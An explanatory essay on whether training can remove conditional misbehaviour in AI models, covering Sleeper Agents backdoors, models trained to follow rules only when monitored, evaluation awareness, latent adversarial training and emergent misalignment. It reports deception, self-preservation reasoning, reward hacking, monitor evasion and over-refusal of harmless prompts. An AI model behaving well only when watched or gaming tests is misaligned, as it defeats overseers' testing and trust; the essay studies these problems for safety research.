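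Finding a number's factors takes more work than checking them, even for a small number like 8,051. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Someone who knows only 8,051 and tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to reach 83. With this method, every two digits added to the number make the range to search about ten times larger, while the multiplication gets only slightly longer. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but nobody had used them to factor RSA-2048.

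Even an adversary who understood this model's rule perfectly couldn't write the input that triggers it. But someone may eventually publish the factors, and a released model could then encounter them. Hubinger calls this kind of case conditional defection. It can arise with any condition that is easier to check than to produce, including non-mathematical ones.

The date is a more ordinary example. Web text usually reveals roughly when it was written, so a model could behave well until its input came from after a certain year. A developer could expose a model that accepted any stated date by typing "2032" into a prompt. A more careful model could behave well until it saw hundreds of web pages that agreed about events after its training, which would be much harder to fake.

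Hubinger also considers a model that has learned to predict what its overseer would object to and misbehaves only where the overseer would see nothing wrong. Developers could construct the exact situation in which such a model misbehaves and still not penalize it.

### Making the model act too early

A model can only infer from its input whether it is probably in real use, so developers can try to supply false evidence. For example, they could place the assistant that lost forty customer records in a fictional company with plausible files, old emails and an impatient manager. If the assistant mistook the company for a real one and hid the loss, the developers would have caught a conditional policy before release. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot.

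This reply depends on a distinction between unplanned and planned failures. If a driving system crashes because it doesn't recognise an oncoming car, the failure is unplanned, since nothing in the system's computation was aimed at a crash. A deceptive model plans its failures, using its own reasoning to choose when to misbehave.

Adversarial training serves a different purpose for surprising failures than for planned ones. Correcting a surprising failure is useful because it prevents harm, so developers should look hardest for the failures that would do the most harm. Exposing a planned failure shows developers what kind of model they have, and a harmless example, such as a lie about forty fictional records, can be as useful for this as a serious one. Greater ability tends to reduce surprising failures, but it also makes a model that plans its failures better at spotting a fake scenario.

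Developers who catch a model misbehaving in a test may still fail to correct it. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it puts the probability of real use above 90%. A very realistic test raises its estimate to 95%, the model misbehaves, and the developers train against that behavior. The training might remove the policy, or it might raise the model's threshold to 99%. Both outcomes fit the training data equally well.

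No honeypot can catch the model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, because the model can multiply any fake factors and see that they are wrong. But that model also behaves well almost everywhere, perhaps for its entire period of use. A model that misbehaves in ordinary use needs a condition that ordinary use satisfies, and developers have a much better chance of imitating that. Their chance depends on how well models can tell the imitation from real use.

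### What Sleeper Agents tested

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known experiment on whether safety training removes a conditional policy. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively only when a specific trigger appeared, which researchers call a backdoor. The models learned this behaviour from direct demonstrations. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training.

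According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adversarial training removed outward signs of deception but not the underlying backdoor policy, so the models became better at concealing it.

A toy model shows how this can happen without any intention to conceal. Suppose a trigger has three parts, and the model misbehaves whenever its score, which is the number of parts present minus 1.5, is above zero. Two parts are then enough. An adversary who doesn't know the full trigger finds inputs with two parts, and training corrects the model's behavior on them by lowering the score by 1. The score for two parts is now −0.5, so the model behaves well on everything the adversary can find, and the attack success rate falls to zero. But the score for all three parts is 0.5, so the model still misbehaves on the full trigger.

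The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues doesn't establish a lower bound on how hard deception is to remove. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats it as one, arguing that if safety training can't remove deception that researchers know about and are targeting, it will do no better against deception that arises by itself. But Hubinger and colleagues trained the model on demonstrations of the behaviour. A tendency that emerged as a by-product of other training might be less firmly established or depend on a vaguer condition, and either could make it easier to remove. It might also be harder to remove, for instance if it were closely tied to the model's useful abilities.

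Researchers call a model built to show a particular bad behaviour a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. That finding concerns methods for reading a model's internals, so it bears only indirectly on whether a backdoor survives safety training. But it is a reason not to assume that one implanted policy represents all conditional policies. *Sleeper Agents* showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a conditional policy that a model already has, but its design could not show how a model would acquire one.

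### Comply always, or comply when watched

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tried to produce a conditional policy that nobody had demonstrated to the model. They started with Kimi K2.6, an openly available language model, and gave it four traits that they thought ordinary training could plausibly produce:

- a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, with its own survival valued only as a means to that
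- a habit of treating rules as means to an end
- a willingness to act on probabilities instead of worst cases
- knowledge of how oversight works

None of the 11,298 synthetic documents and 718 example episodes used to instil these traits showed the model acting differently when monitored.

They then applied reinforcement learning in three tasks. In each, following a company rule meant helping users less than the model could, and a file in the working environment showed whether a reviewer was monitoring the session. According to a policy document, breaking the rule could end the model's deployment. The reward depended on task quality and on following the rule. The reviewer was present in every training episode, so a model that always followed the rule would earn the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored.

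The researchers measured how much more often the model followed the rule with monitoring than without it. The table gives this gap in percentage points, with the results after training averaged over four runs.

| Task | What the rule required | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Push the paid plan on users who needed only the free one | 10 | 95 |
| Code | Skip the error checks for users who didn't pay | 1 | 61 |
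| Sensitive questions | Withhold answers on biology and cybersecurity, or pass the questions to a weaker model | 18 | 43 |

The model's written reasoning changed too. In one passage from before reinforcement learning, it weighed the harm of overcharging a charity against the loss to future users if a reviewer had it taken out of service. Reasoning of this kind was why it complied in 2% to 26% of monitored episodes before training and in 92% to 100% afterward.

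Models trained on one task also showed the gap on the other two, with averages between 42 and 92 points, and the gap persisted when the researchers put the information about monitoring in a different file or format. It did not extend to two tests from another research group in which a model could protect itself from replacement or shutdown. Developers usually train broadly in the hope that behavior will carry over to new situations, but in this experiment the behavior that carried over depended on whether the model was being watched.

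These models were not dangerous, since they gave customers the cheaper plan that suited them when nobody was watching. The three tasks are variations on one conflict, and the researchers chose the traits and worded the requests so that oversight would matter. Training lasted only 20 steps. In some runs on the code and sensitive-question tasks, the gap peaked early and then shrank, so longer training might have led to unconditional compliance. The researchers reproduced the full result on one other model and part of it on a second, but could not reproduce it on Nemotron models.

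### Training directly against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training aimed at this problem. The researchers did not think current models were capable of full scheming, so they measured covert actions, such as lying, withholding information, deliberately breaking rules and underperforming on purpose. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two models that write out their reasoning before answering, learned to consult a written specification that prohibited covert actions and called for openness. The training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and included examples meant to stop the models from refusing normal requests.

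The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments, which went well beyond the situations used in training. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A roughly 30-fold reduction in unfamiliar situations is hard to explain if training only fixed the models' behavior case by case.

This result is easier to explain with a conditional policy, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test or in training, and the anti-scheming training made it more explicit. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning and rarer when they added them, so this awareness accounted for some of the good behaviour.

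Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and recognises a share s of them. Its overall rate of covert action is then (1 − s) times its rate in the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises half, an overall rate of 0.4% means 0.8% in the rest, still far below 13%. Awareness alone could explain the result only if the rate in unrecognised tests had stayed at 13%, which would require o3 to recognise 1 − 0.4/13, or about 97%, of the tests. The calculation assumes that recognised and unrecognised tests would otherwise be equally likely to elicit covert action. It also can't rule out that o3 recognised 97% of them, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

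Other results from the study were less encouraging. In some of the remaining cases, the models cited the rules correctly while breaking them, or misquoted them to justify what they did. The researchers also gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Anti-scheming training suppressed this goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. When the researchers trained a corrected model further for performance alone, covert actions increased again.

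### How the awareness arises

A follow-up that OpenAI published in March 2026 traced the start of o3's reasoning about tests to an early stage of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the stage contained no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

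The researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya treat this as part of a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. For instance, a model given an impossible programming task may consider whether hidden tests will check its work. Such reasoning helps a model earn almost any kind of reward, so they think heavy reinforcement learning may tend to produce it in capable models generally. They also point out that a model could get through alignment training by working out what each environment rewards, without acquiring the motives its developers intended.

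They compared o3 at the end of the stage they studied with the released version, which had been through alignment training. In a test where the model may have an incentive to falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. In the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a third test, where the model learns that a high score will have unwelcome consequences for it, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

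Schoen and Nitishinskaya are cautious about the first of these results, an apparent success for alignment training, because the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or may only have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Training directly against such thoughts could make them harder to see without removing them. Trying to detect or change them inside the network is a different kind of fix.

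### Evaluation awareness in newer models

Newer models are better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of closed models the newest scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's activations.

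A model with a score of 0.89 can follow a careful conditional policy without recognising every test, by misbehaving only on the inputs that look most real. Suppose that how real inputs seem to the model follows two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use, which overlap just enough to give 0.89. Suppose also that the model misbehaves only when an input seems more real than all but one in a million tests. It would then have a fair chance of passing a million tests without a failure, yet it would misbehave in about one real conversation in 800. The exact figure depends on the tails of the curves, which may have a different shape in a real model.

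Models' ability to recognise tests has already limited what outside evaluators can conclude. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in which Apollo Research gave the model's strong evaluation awareness as one reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

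This evidence does not show that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell tests from real use, not whether they act on the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning being in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do.

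Other models do respond strongly when told outright about monitoring. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers, by an average of about 5 percentage points for the least affected model and 50 for the most affected. These models had not been specially trained to scheme, though the experimenters supplied both the conflict and the cue.

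A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, published in November 2026, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually fear the reverse, that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. The models did mention being in an evaluation more often in the test, in 57.0% to 83.7% of runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

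The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. When they correctly inferred that it was testing whether they would respect the warning, they respected it in 61.3% of runs. When they thought it was testing whether they would resist malicious planted instructions, they respected the warning in only 22.8% of runs, presumably because they took the warning itself for a planted instruction. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models are a small sample.

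The result is evidence against the simple view that models fake good behaviour for evaluators. It also confirms that a model's behaviour in a test can depend on its beliefs about the test, which makes a clean record hard to interpret. A model will look worse than it is if it guesses wrongly about what an evaluator wants, and may look better than it is if it guesses correctly.

Tests are still informative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models that did better in Hsu and Arnesen's test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them. In July 2026 OpenAI had also reported that improvement on evaluations it built from real incidents with a long-running agent led to safer behaviour after release. The improvement should not have carried over if every model had recognised such tests and behaved well only in them. These are the company's own findings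 about failures that were already known, and they can't rule out a model that behaves well until a rarer condition occurs.

### Does training produce such models?

The argument from conditional policies proves that a model that behaves perfectly in training could still behave badly elsewhere. It doesn't prove that this is likely, because a policy needs some reason to arise as well as a way to survive training. For example, a model that behaves perfectly in training could also misbehave only when a user mentions a particular animal in a sonnet, but nobody worries much about that because there is no obvious reason for such a policy to arise.

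Ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to learn the RSA-2048 rule, because the rule earns no reward on any training input and following it requires storing a 617-digit number. Hubinger's scenario instead assumes a model that already aims to look aligned in training and do something else later. The example shows why adversarial training might never catch such a model.

A condition such as "someone is monitoring" needs much less explanation. Models already distinguish tests from real use, and reinforcement learning made o3 reason more about oversight, though no one intended it to. We would still need to explain why a model that recognises oversight would act differently because of it, and how it acquired a goal that makes doing so worthwhile. There is less evidence that these arise together in ordinary models. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues cite a study by Hopman and colleagues, which found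 that unless prompts encouraged scheming, unmodified models schemed only rarely in realistic settings and the behaviour was fragile. Rarity in tests is weaker evidence for scheming than for most behaviours, because a capable schemer would try to make its scheming look rare.

A model that never fails and a model that behaves well only when it detects that it isn't in real use would both pass the tests, so more clean results can't distinguish them. Experiments that compare how training leads to each kind of model are more informative.

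*Training Natural Schemers* includes such a comparison. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to a control model that lacked the goal of helping everyone and the instrumental view of rules. In two of the three tasks, the control's behavior showed no dependence on monitoring afterwards. In the third it showed some, but the model's reasoning was mostly about following the rule rather than oversight. The control had received far less fine-tuning beforehand, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the implanted traits from the effect of the extra training used to instill them. Still, the control learned to comply largely regardless of monitoring, while the other model learned to comply when watched, even though both were trained on the same kinds of situation, with a reviewer always present and the same rule for assigning reward.

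## Can training reach situations that no one can write down?

People can often describe an input that would make a model fail even when nobody can produce it, for example "a prompt that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". Relaxed adversarial training is a proposal to penalise a model for what it would do in situations that developers can only describe. Latent adversarial training, which researchers have tried on real models, disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input, in the hope of causing the failure without the input that would normally trigger it.

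### Penalties for described situations

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, and Hubinger developed it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. It aims only for acceptable behaviour rather than good performance, so a model may make honest mistakes or fail to do anything interesting. Christiano wanted to define "acceptable" so that developers would be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. He also wanted a definition that would not make a hard training problem much harder. A ban on deceiving people might meet both conditions.

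The adversary looks for a pseudo-input, a description that fits some possible inputs and not others. Some descriptions are unfair. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" assumes the failure it is meant to test for, so even an excellent model would fail on it. Christiano wanted to exclude such descriptions. Hubinger's version allows them but takes into account how likely a real input is to fit:

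penalty = P(α(x)) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x, given α(x)).

M is the model, x is an input from deployment, and α(x) means that x fits the description α. An unfair description adds very little to a good model's penalty because hardly any real input would fit it.

Suppose one deployment input in a million contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the model misbehaves on 90% of those. The penalty for this description is 0.9 in a million. Suppose the model also has a second trigger, which occurs in one input in two million and leads to misbehaviour 80% of the time. The penalty for describing only that trigger is 0.4 in a million. If the triggers never occur together, the true failure rate is 1.3 in a million, and the adversary can reach it with the description "contains either trigger". If the probabilities are accurate, the penalty never exceeds the true rate, but it is too low whenever the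 description leaves out some failures.

An overseer has to estimate both probabilities. In the simplest version, the overseer is a person who can consult the model while answering. The adversary could offer the description "any input on which the model behaves unacceptably", and the overseer would then have to estimate the whole failure rate without the adversary's help. This is the Alignment Research Center's problem of low-probability estimation. Hubinger still sees two uses for a separate adversary. Developers can require its descriptions to be in a form the overseer can easily check, and they can train it directly to find descriptions that raise the estimate.

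### What the overseer would have to know

Because the overseer consults the model, a bad model could corrupt its own oversight. Hubinger suggests consulting an earlier version that developers trust instead. If the overseer finds a problem, developers can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it. This works only if the model can't learn to deceive the overseer between two checks.

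Even with a trustworthy overseer, the proposal needs four things to be true:

1. When the overseer estimates a low failure rate, the true rate is low.
2. For any model with a high failure rate, there is some description that would lead the overseer to a high estimate.
3. The adversary can find that description without too much work.
4. Training can find a capable model that the overseer can confidently rate as safe.

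Caution helps with the second and third conditions, because an overseer who assumes that a model may be dangerous until there is good evidence otherwise will reject a bad model that nobody understands. But that overseer will also reject a good one that nobody understands, so Hubinger considers the fourth condition the most critical.

In the RSA-2048 case, an overseer who could read the network might find the stored number, a multiplication whose result the network compares with that number, and a link from the comparison to the output. That would be enough to estimate what the model would do. Hubinger also argues that a condition the model can't detect can't affect its behaviour, so the overseer only has to consider the much smaller set of conditions that the model can detect.

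This argument is less helpful for a model that doesn't have a trigger yet. Hubinger describes a model that is not deceptive now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. Identifying the model's present triggers would not be enough, because the overseer would have to predict the result of reasoning that the model has not done.

Hubinger concludes that the proposal has little chance of working without much better ways to understand a model's internals. He suggests inspecting the trained network, rewarding it during training for being understandable, and designing it to be easier to understand, and he thinks developers will probably need some combination of these. His standard is very high, since the overseer would need more information about the model than the model has.

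### Training against a detector

A reader of Hubinger's proposal objected that training on the overseer's verdict could make bad behaviour harder to detect. The training signal is the same whether the model stops behaving unacceptably or continues in a way that the overseer fails to notice, because the penalty decreases in both cases.

Suppose training could end in any of 1,000 models, of which 100 are deceptive, and the overseer's check misses five of those. A developer who picks models at random until one passes will end up with a deceptive model in 5 of 905 cases, or about 0.6%. If training instead adjusts a failing model until it passes, the result will likely resemble the original. If the original was deceptive, the result could easily be one of the five. A check that is quite reliable on models never trained against it can therefore be much less reliable on models that were.

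Hubinger replied that the check doesn't have to work on a deceptive model, because its purpose is to prevent the model from becoming deceptive. As long as the model isn't deceptive, the only danger is that training overfits to the check's mistakes, which he thinks is a solvable problem. He hopes to use the check to enforce some property that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as myopia, a lack of concern for anything beyond the immediate task.

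The reply weakens the objection but depends heavily on timing. o3's remarks about being in a test became more common during reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. These remarks are not deception, but they suggest that developers may start oversight too late if they wait until safety training. Ordinary overfitting, without any deception, can also leave serious failures in place. Redwood's team, for example, suspected that its filter had learned to recognise its contractors' passages.

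### Disturbing the activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, drew on posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for a method that doesn't need an overseer who understands the model. It divides the network at one layer. The part up to that layer, f, turns an input x into activations f(x), and the rest, g, turns those activations into an output. The formula is the one for ordinary adversarial training, except that the adversary adds its change δ to the activations instead of the input:

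min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

As before, θ stands for the weights, L is the loss and y is the target output. ‖δ‖ is the size of the disturbance, and ε is the largest size allowed.

A toy example shows why one change to a model's activations might represent many inputs. Suppose a model checks its input for the factors of RSA-2048 and records the result in one activation, s, which is 1 if they are present and 0 otherwise. Later layers misbehave when s is above 0.5. An adversary who can change activations can cause the misbehavior on a harmless question by raising s to 0.6, without factoring anything. Since s would be 1 whether the factors arrived in an email, a web page or a piece of code, a correction to how later layers use s can apply to all of these inputs.

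The effect of training depends on the size of the bound. With ε = 0.4, the adversary can't make the model misbehave, so training changes nothing. With ε = 0.6, training might disconnect s from the output, or it might only raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Either change removes every failure within the bound, but a model with the higher threshold still misbehaves when the real factors appear and s is 1.

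The choice of layer also matters. If the adversary acts before the model has checked the factors, it has to supply activations that represent the factors themselves, which is about as hard as writing them in a prompt. If it acts after the check, it only has to change s. Very close to the output, it could force the model to produce particular harmful words whatever the model's tendencies, so we would learn nothing about the trigger from training there.

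### Removing backdoors without their triggers

Casper and colleagues implanted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained the models further on data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random disturbances of the activations. For the text models, ordinary adversarial training disturbed the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the start of the network) because searching over actual words is much harder.

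They trained each method with several values of ε and plotted performance on normal inputs against robustness. The table compares how much each method improved the best available trade-offs between the two, measured as the area under the resulting curve.

| Model's task | Gain on new attacks, relative to ordinary adversarial training | Gain on backdoors, relative to ordinary adversarial training |
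|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 68% larger | 68% larger for artificial patches, 1.5% larger for natural features |
| Detecting injuries in Redwood's fiction data | 1.1% larger | 1.0% larger |
| Writing text (Llama-2-7B-chat) | Not tested | Better with one dataset, worse with another |

The new attacks on the photograph classifier came from 18 methods not used in training. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to them. Latent adversarial training did much better, but its advantage nearly disappeared when the trigger was a natural feature of a photograph, and it was very small on the injury task. The language model had the same eight backdoors with both datasets, but the better method depended on the dataset. Under some settings, all three methods strengthened these backdoors, even though two of them searched for the most damaging disturbance.

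In these experiments the adversary only pushed the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target by pairing each harmful request with both a refusal and a harmful answer. The adversary searched for a disturbance that made the harmful answer more likely, and training then taught the model to refuse despite it. The adversary disturbed four layers at once, spaced through the network.

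For Llama-3-8B, they compared this with plain refusal training, which used no disturbances. The table gives attack success rates. The last column also includes disturbances of the embeddings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the deeper layers.

| Attack | Before training | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
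| The attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| A search finds text to add to the request (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| A different search of the same kind (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG combined with many example answers | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model had not trained on any of these attacks, so the effect carried over to new inputs. General knowledge seemed to suffer only slightly, with a test score of 61.3%, compared with 63.9% for refusal training. On all but one measure, the method matched or beat an adversarial training method that searched for attacks in actual text, when both were tested on the older Llama-2-7B-chat, and it used over 700 times less computation. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find jailbreaks by hand, and they note that the automatic judge may have counted many failed attacks as successes.

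Their backdoor experiment bears more directly on the tail. They took five models in which another research group had implanted a keyword that made the model answer harmful requests. They did not use the keyword, and they trained against a separate collection of harmful text instead of the models' own triggered answers. A reward model scored how safe the answers were, with higher scores for safer ones. Three of the five models had these results:

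| Trigger | Original model, with trigger | Ordinary preference training, with trigger | Latent adversarial training, with trigger | Latent adversarial training, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, had almost no effect on the "ILoveAppleJuice" backdoor. Latent adversarial training improved all three models a great deal, although no training input contained the trigger. But the trigger still affected their behaviour, since all three scored lower with it than without it, by almost four points in the case of "ILoveAppleJuice". Sheshadri and colleagues therefore go too far when they say their results suggest that the method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*.

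The method also requires developers to know roughly what the misbehaviour looks like. Here it was harmful text, which is easy to collect. Developers would have to think of different examples for a model that subtly sabotages safety research or hides the loss of forty customer records. An adversary without a target avoids this requirement, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that training with an untargeted adversary gave much worse protection against some jailbreaks than training with a targeted one. A keyword is also a far simpler trigger than a judgement that the model is probably in real use.

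A further experiment tested whether the method removes an unwanted ability or only suppresses it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to lose dangerous knowledge of biology, then retrained it repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. With one common method of unlearning, the model's best score on a multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, fell from 62.5% to 37.4% and returned to 63.0% after retraining. When they added latent adversarial training, it fell to 26.9% and returned to 55.4%. This made the knowledge harder to restore, but most of it came back, so much of it must still have been in the weights.

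### What a bound on activations covers

Suppose training makes the model give the target output y under every allowed disturbance to the activations at one layer. The model will then also give y for any new input whose activations at that layer are within ε of those of a training input. Wang and colleagues assumed a protected zone of this kind around each training prompt, and latent adversarial training is meant to create one. Since the zone is continuous, it can include inputs that nobody has listed or could list.

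Many real inputs may still fall outside the range of disturbances used in training. A trigger that changes 36 activations by 1 each produces a total change of length √36 = 6, while one that changes 100 activations by 1 each produces a change of length 10. A bound of 6 would include the first trigger but not the second, even though neither changes any single activation by more than 1. Training also changes the part of the network before the disturbed layer, so inputs whose activations were close together at that layer can move apart.

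The zone can also include inputs for which y is the wrong answer. If the training input is a request for help with a crime and y is a refusal, the model has to refuse every harmless question whose activations fall within the zone. Widening the zone to cover more disguised requests may therefore also cover more harmless ones.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) found a problem of this kind in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained Qwen3-8B with the targeted method and tested it on harmless prompts that look harmful. The original model refused 53% of them, and the trained model refused 99%. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found broader damage in Llama-2-7B-chat. After latent adversarial training, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 78% to 13%, and its score on a test of school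 mathematics fell from 24.4% to 7.7%.

These results seriously weaken the earlier claim of minimal side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their version of the same Llama model complied with 96.2% of harmless requests. The two groups used different sets of requests, so the figures are not directly comparable. The problem barely showed in general knowledge scores, which fell only from 46.4% to 43.8% in Le and colleagues' test. Some of the robustness to jailbreaks therefore probably came from a general tendency to refuse, at least in these versions of the models.

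A disturbance may also produce activations that no prompt could. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) examined steering, in which researchers add a fixed pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It looked for prompts that would give exactly the same activations and reports evidence that none exist, though there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Steering is not the same as an adversary's disturbance, but the same concern applies to both.

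Training on an artificial state can be useful even if no input produces exactly that state, because later layers may respond to it much as they would to a real one nearby. Casper and colleagues count the freedom to go beyond states that inputs produce as an advantage, because it may reach failures that a search over inputs would miss. To keep the disturbances from becoming too unnatural, they held the activations within the range of values that occurred in the same batch of undisturbed inputs. But values within that range can still form a combination that no input produces, and training the model to handle it may reduce the model's performance without preventing any real failure.

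Nobody has a principled way to choose which layer to disturb or what bound to put on the size of the disturbance. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and preferred fairly early ones in the text models (the third of 24 and the fourth of 32). They found that the method was sensitive to this choice and that the size of a disturbance was hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with a bound of 6. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which trained models not to leak private information, used four layers at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the way through the network, with a bound of 2. Activations vary in scale between models and layers, so a bound of 6 in one experiment isn't necessarily looser than a bound of 2 in another. Developers can tune these settings against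 known failures, but they can't check whether the same settings suit a failure they have never seen.

Latent adversarial training therefore moves the coverage problem from inputs to activations. This can make the problem much easier, because a network may represent countless inputs through a few internal features. In the backdoor experiment, the benefit extended to a trigger that nobody had supplied. On the proportion account, training shaped a disposition in those models, since it raised the share of safe answers in cases outside the training set. But some exceptions remained, and a conditional policy could survive among them if its trigger lies outside the bound or if the network spreads it over activations that the adversary doesn't disturb.

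### Personality statements in place of harmful requests

Merzouk and colleagues also used latent adversarial training without trying to cover harmful situations. They replaced 4,947 harmful prompts with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The model had to disagree with the statements while the adversary disturbed its activations to make it agree. None of the statements mentioned jailbreaks or dangerous requests.

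On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell to nearly zero for direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak, two of which searched for weaknesses in the trained model itself. The model refused 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 99% after training on harmful requests. This advantage may depend on the model or the exact method, since Le and colleagues reported refusal rates of 97.3% for their version of personality training and 99.6% for the standard method.

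The statements might have strengthened something like a broad trait of decency, or the disturbances might have made the model less willing or less able to answer any difficult request. To separate these explanations, both groups reversed the answers, training the model to agree with statements such as "I insult people". Le and colleagues found that reversed training left Llama-3-8B more vulnerable than the original model to most attacks, which supports the first explanation. Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed training, like training on the original answers, could eventually reduce attack success on Qwen3-8B, but only with a severe loss of general ability.

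A low attack success rate is weak evidence of a good disposition unless the model remains useful. Merzouk and colleagues compared model versions on which attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. The version trained to reject bad traits kept at least 19% more of its score on a general knowledge test than any other version, including one trained on traits unrelated to safety. The researchers tested only models with seven to eight billion parameters and did not design an attack specifically against this kind of training.

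## Can training on a few situations produce a broad disposition?

If training on 66 personality statements can make a model harder to jailbreak, the range of situations in training may matter less than what the model learns from them. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training led to undesirable behavior in other situations.

### One fault, many kinds of misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow fault leads to worse misconduct across a wide range of other situations.

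Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, such as by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In an experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), models that learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments became misaligned on unrelated tasks, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Their misaligned behaviour included attempts to sabotage safety research. It began at about the same point in training as the reward hacking, according to *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

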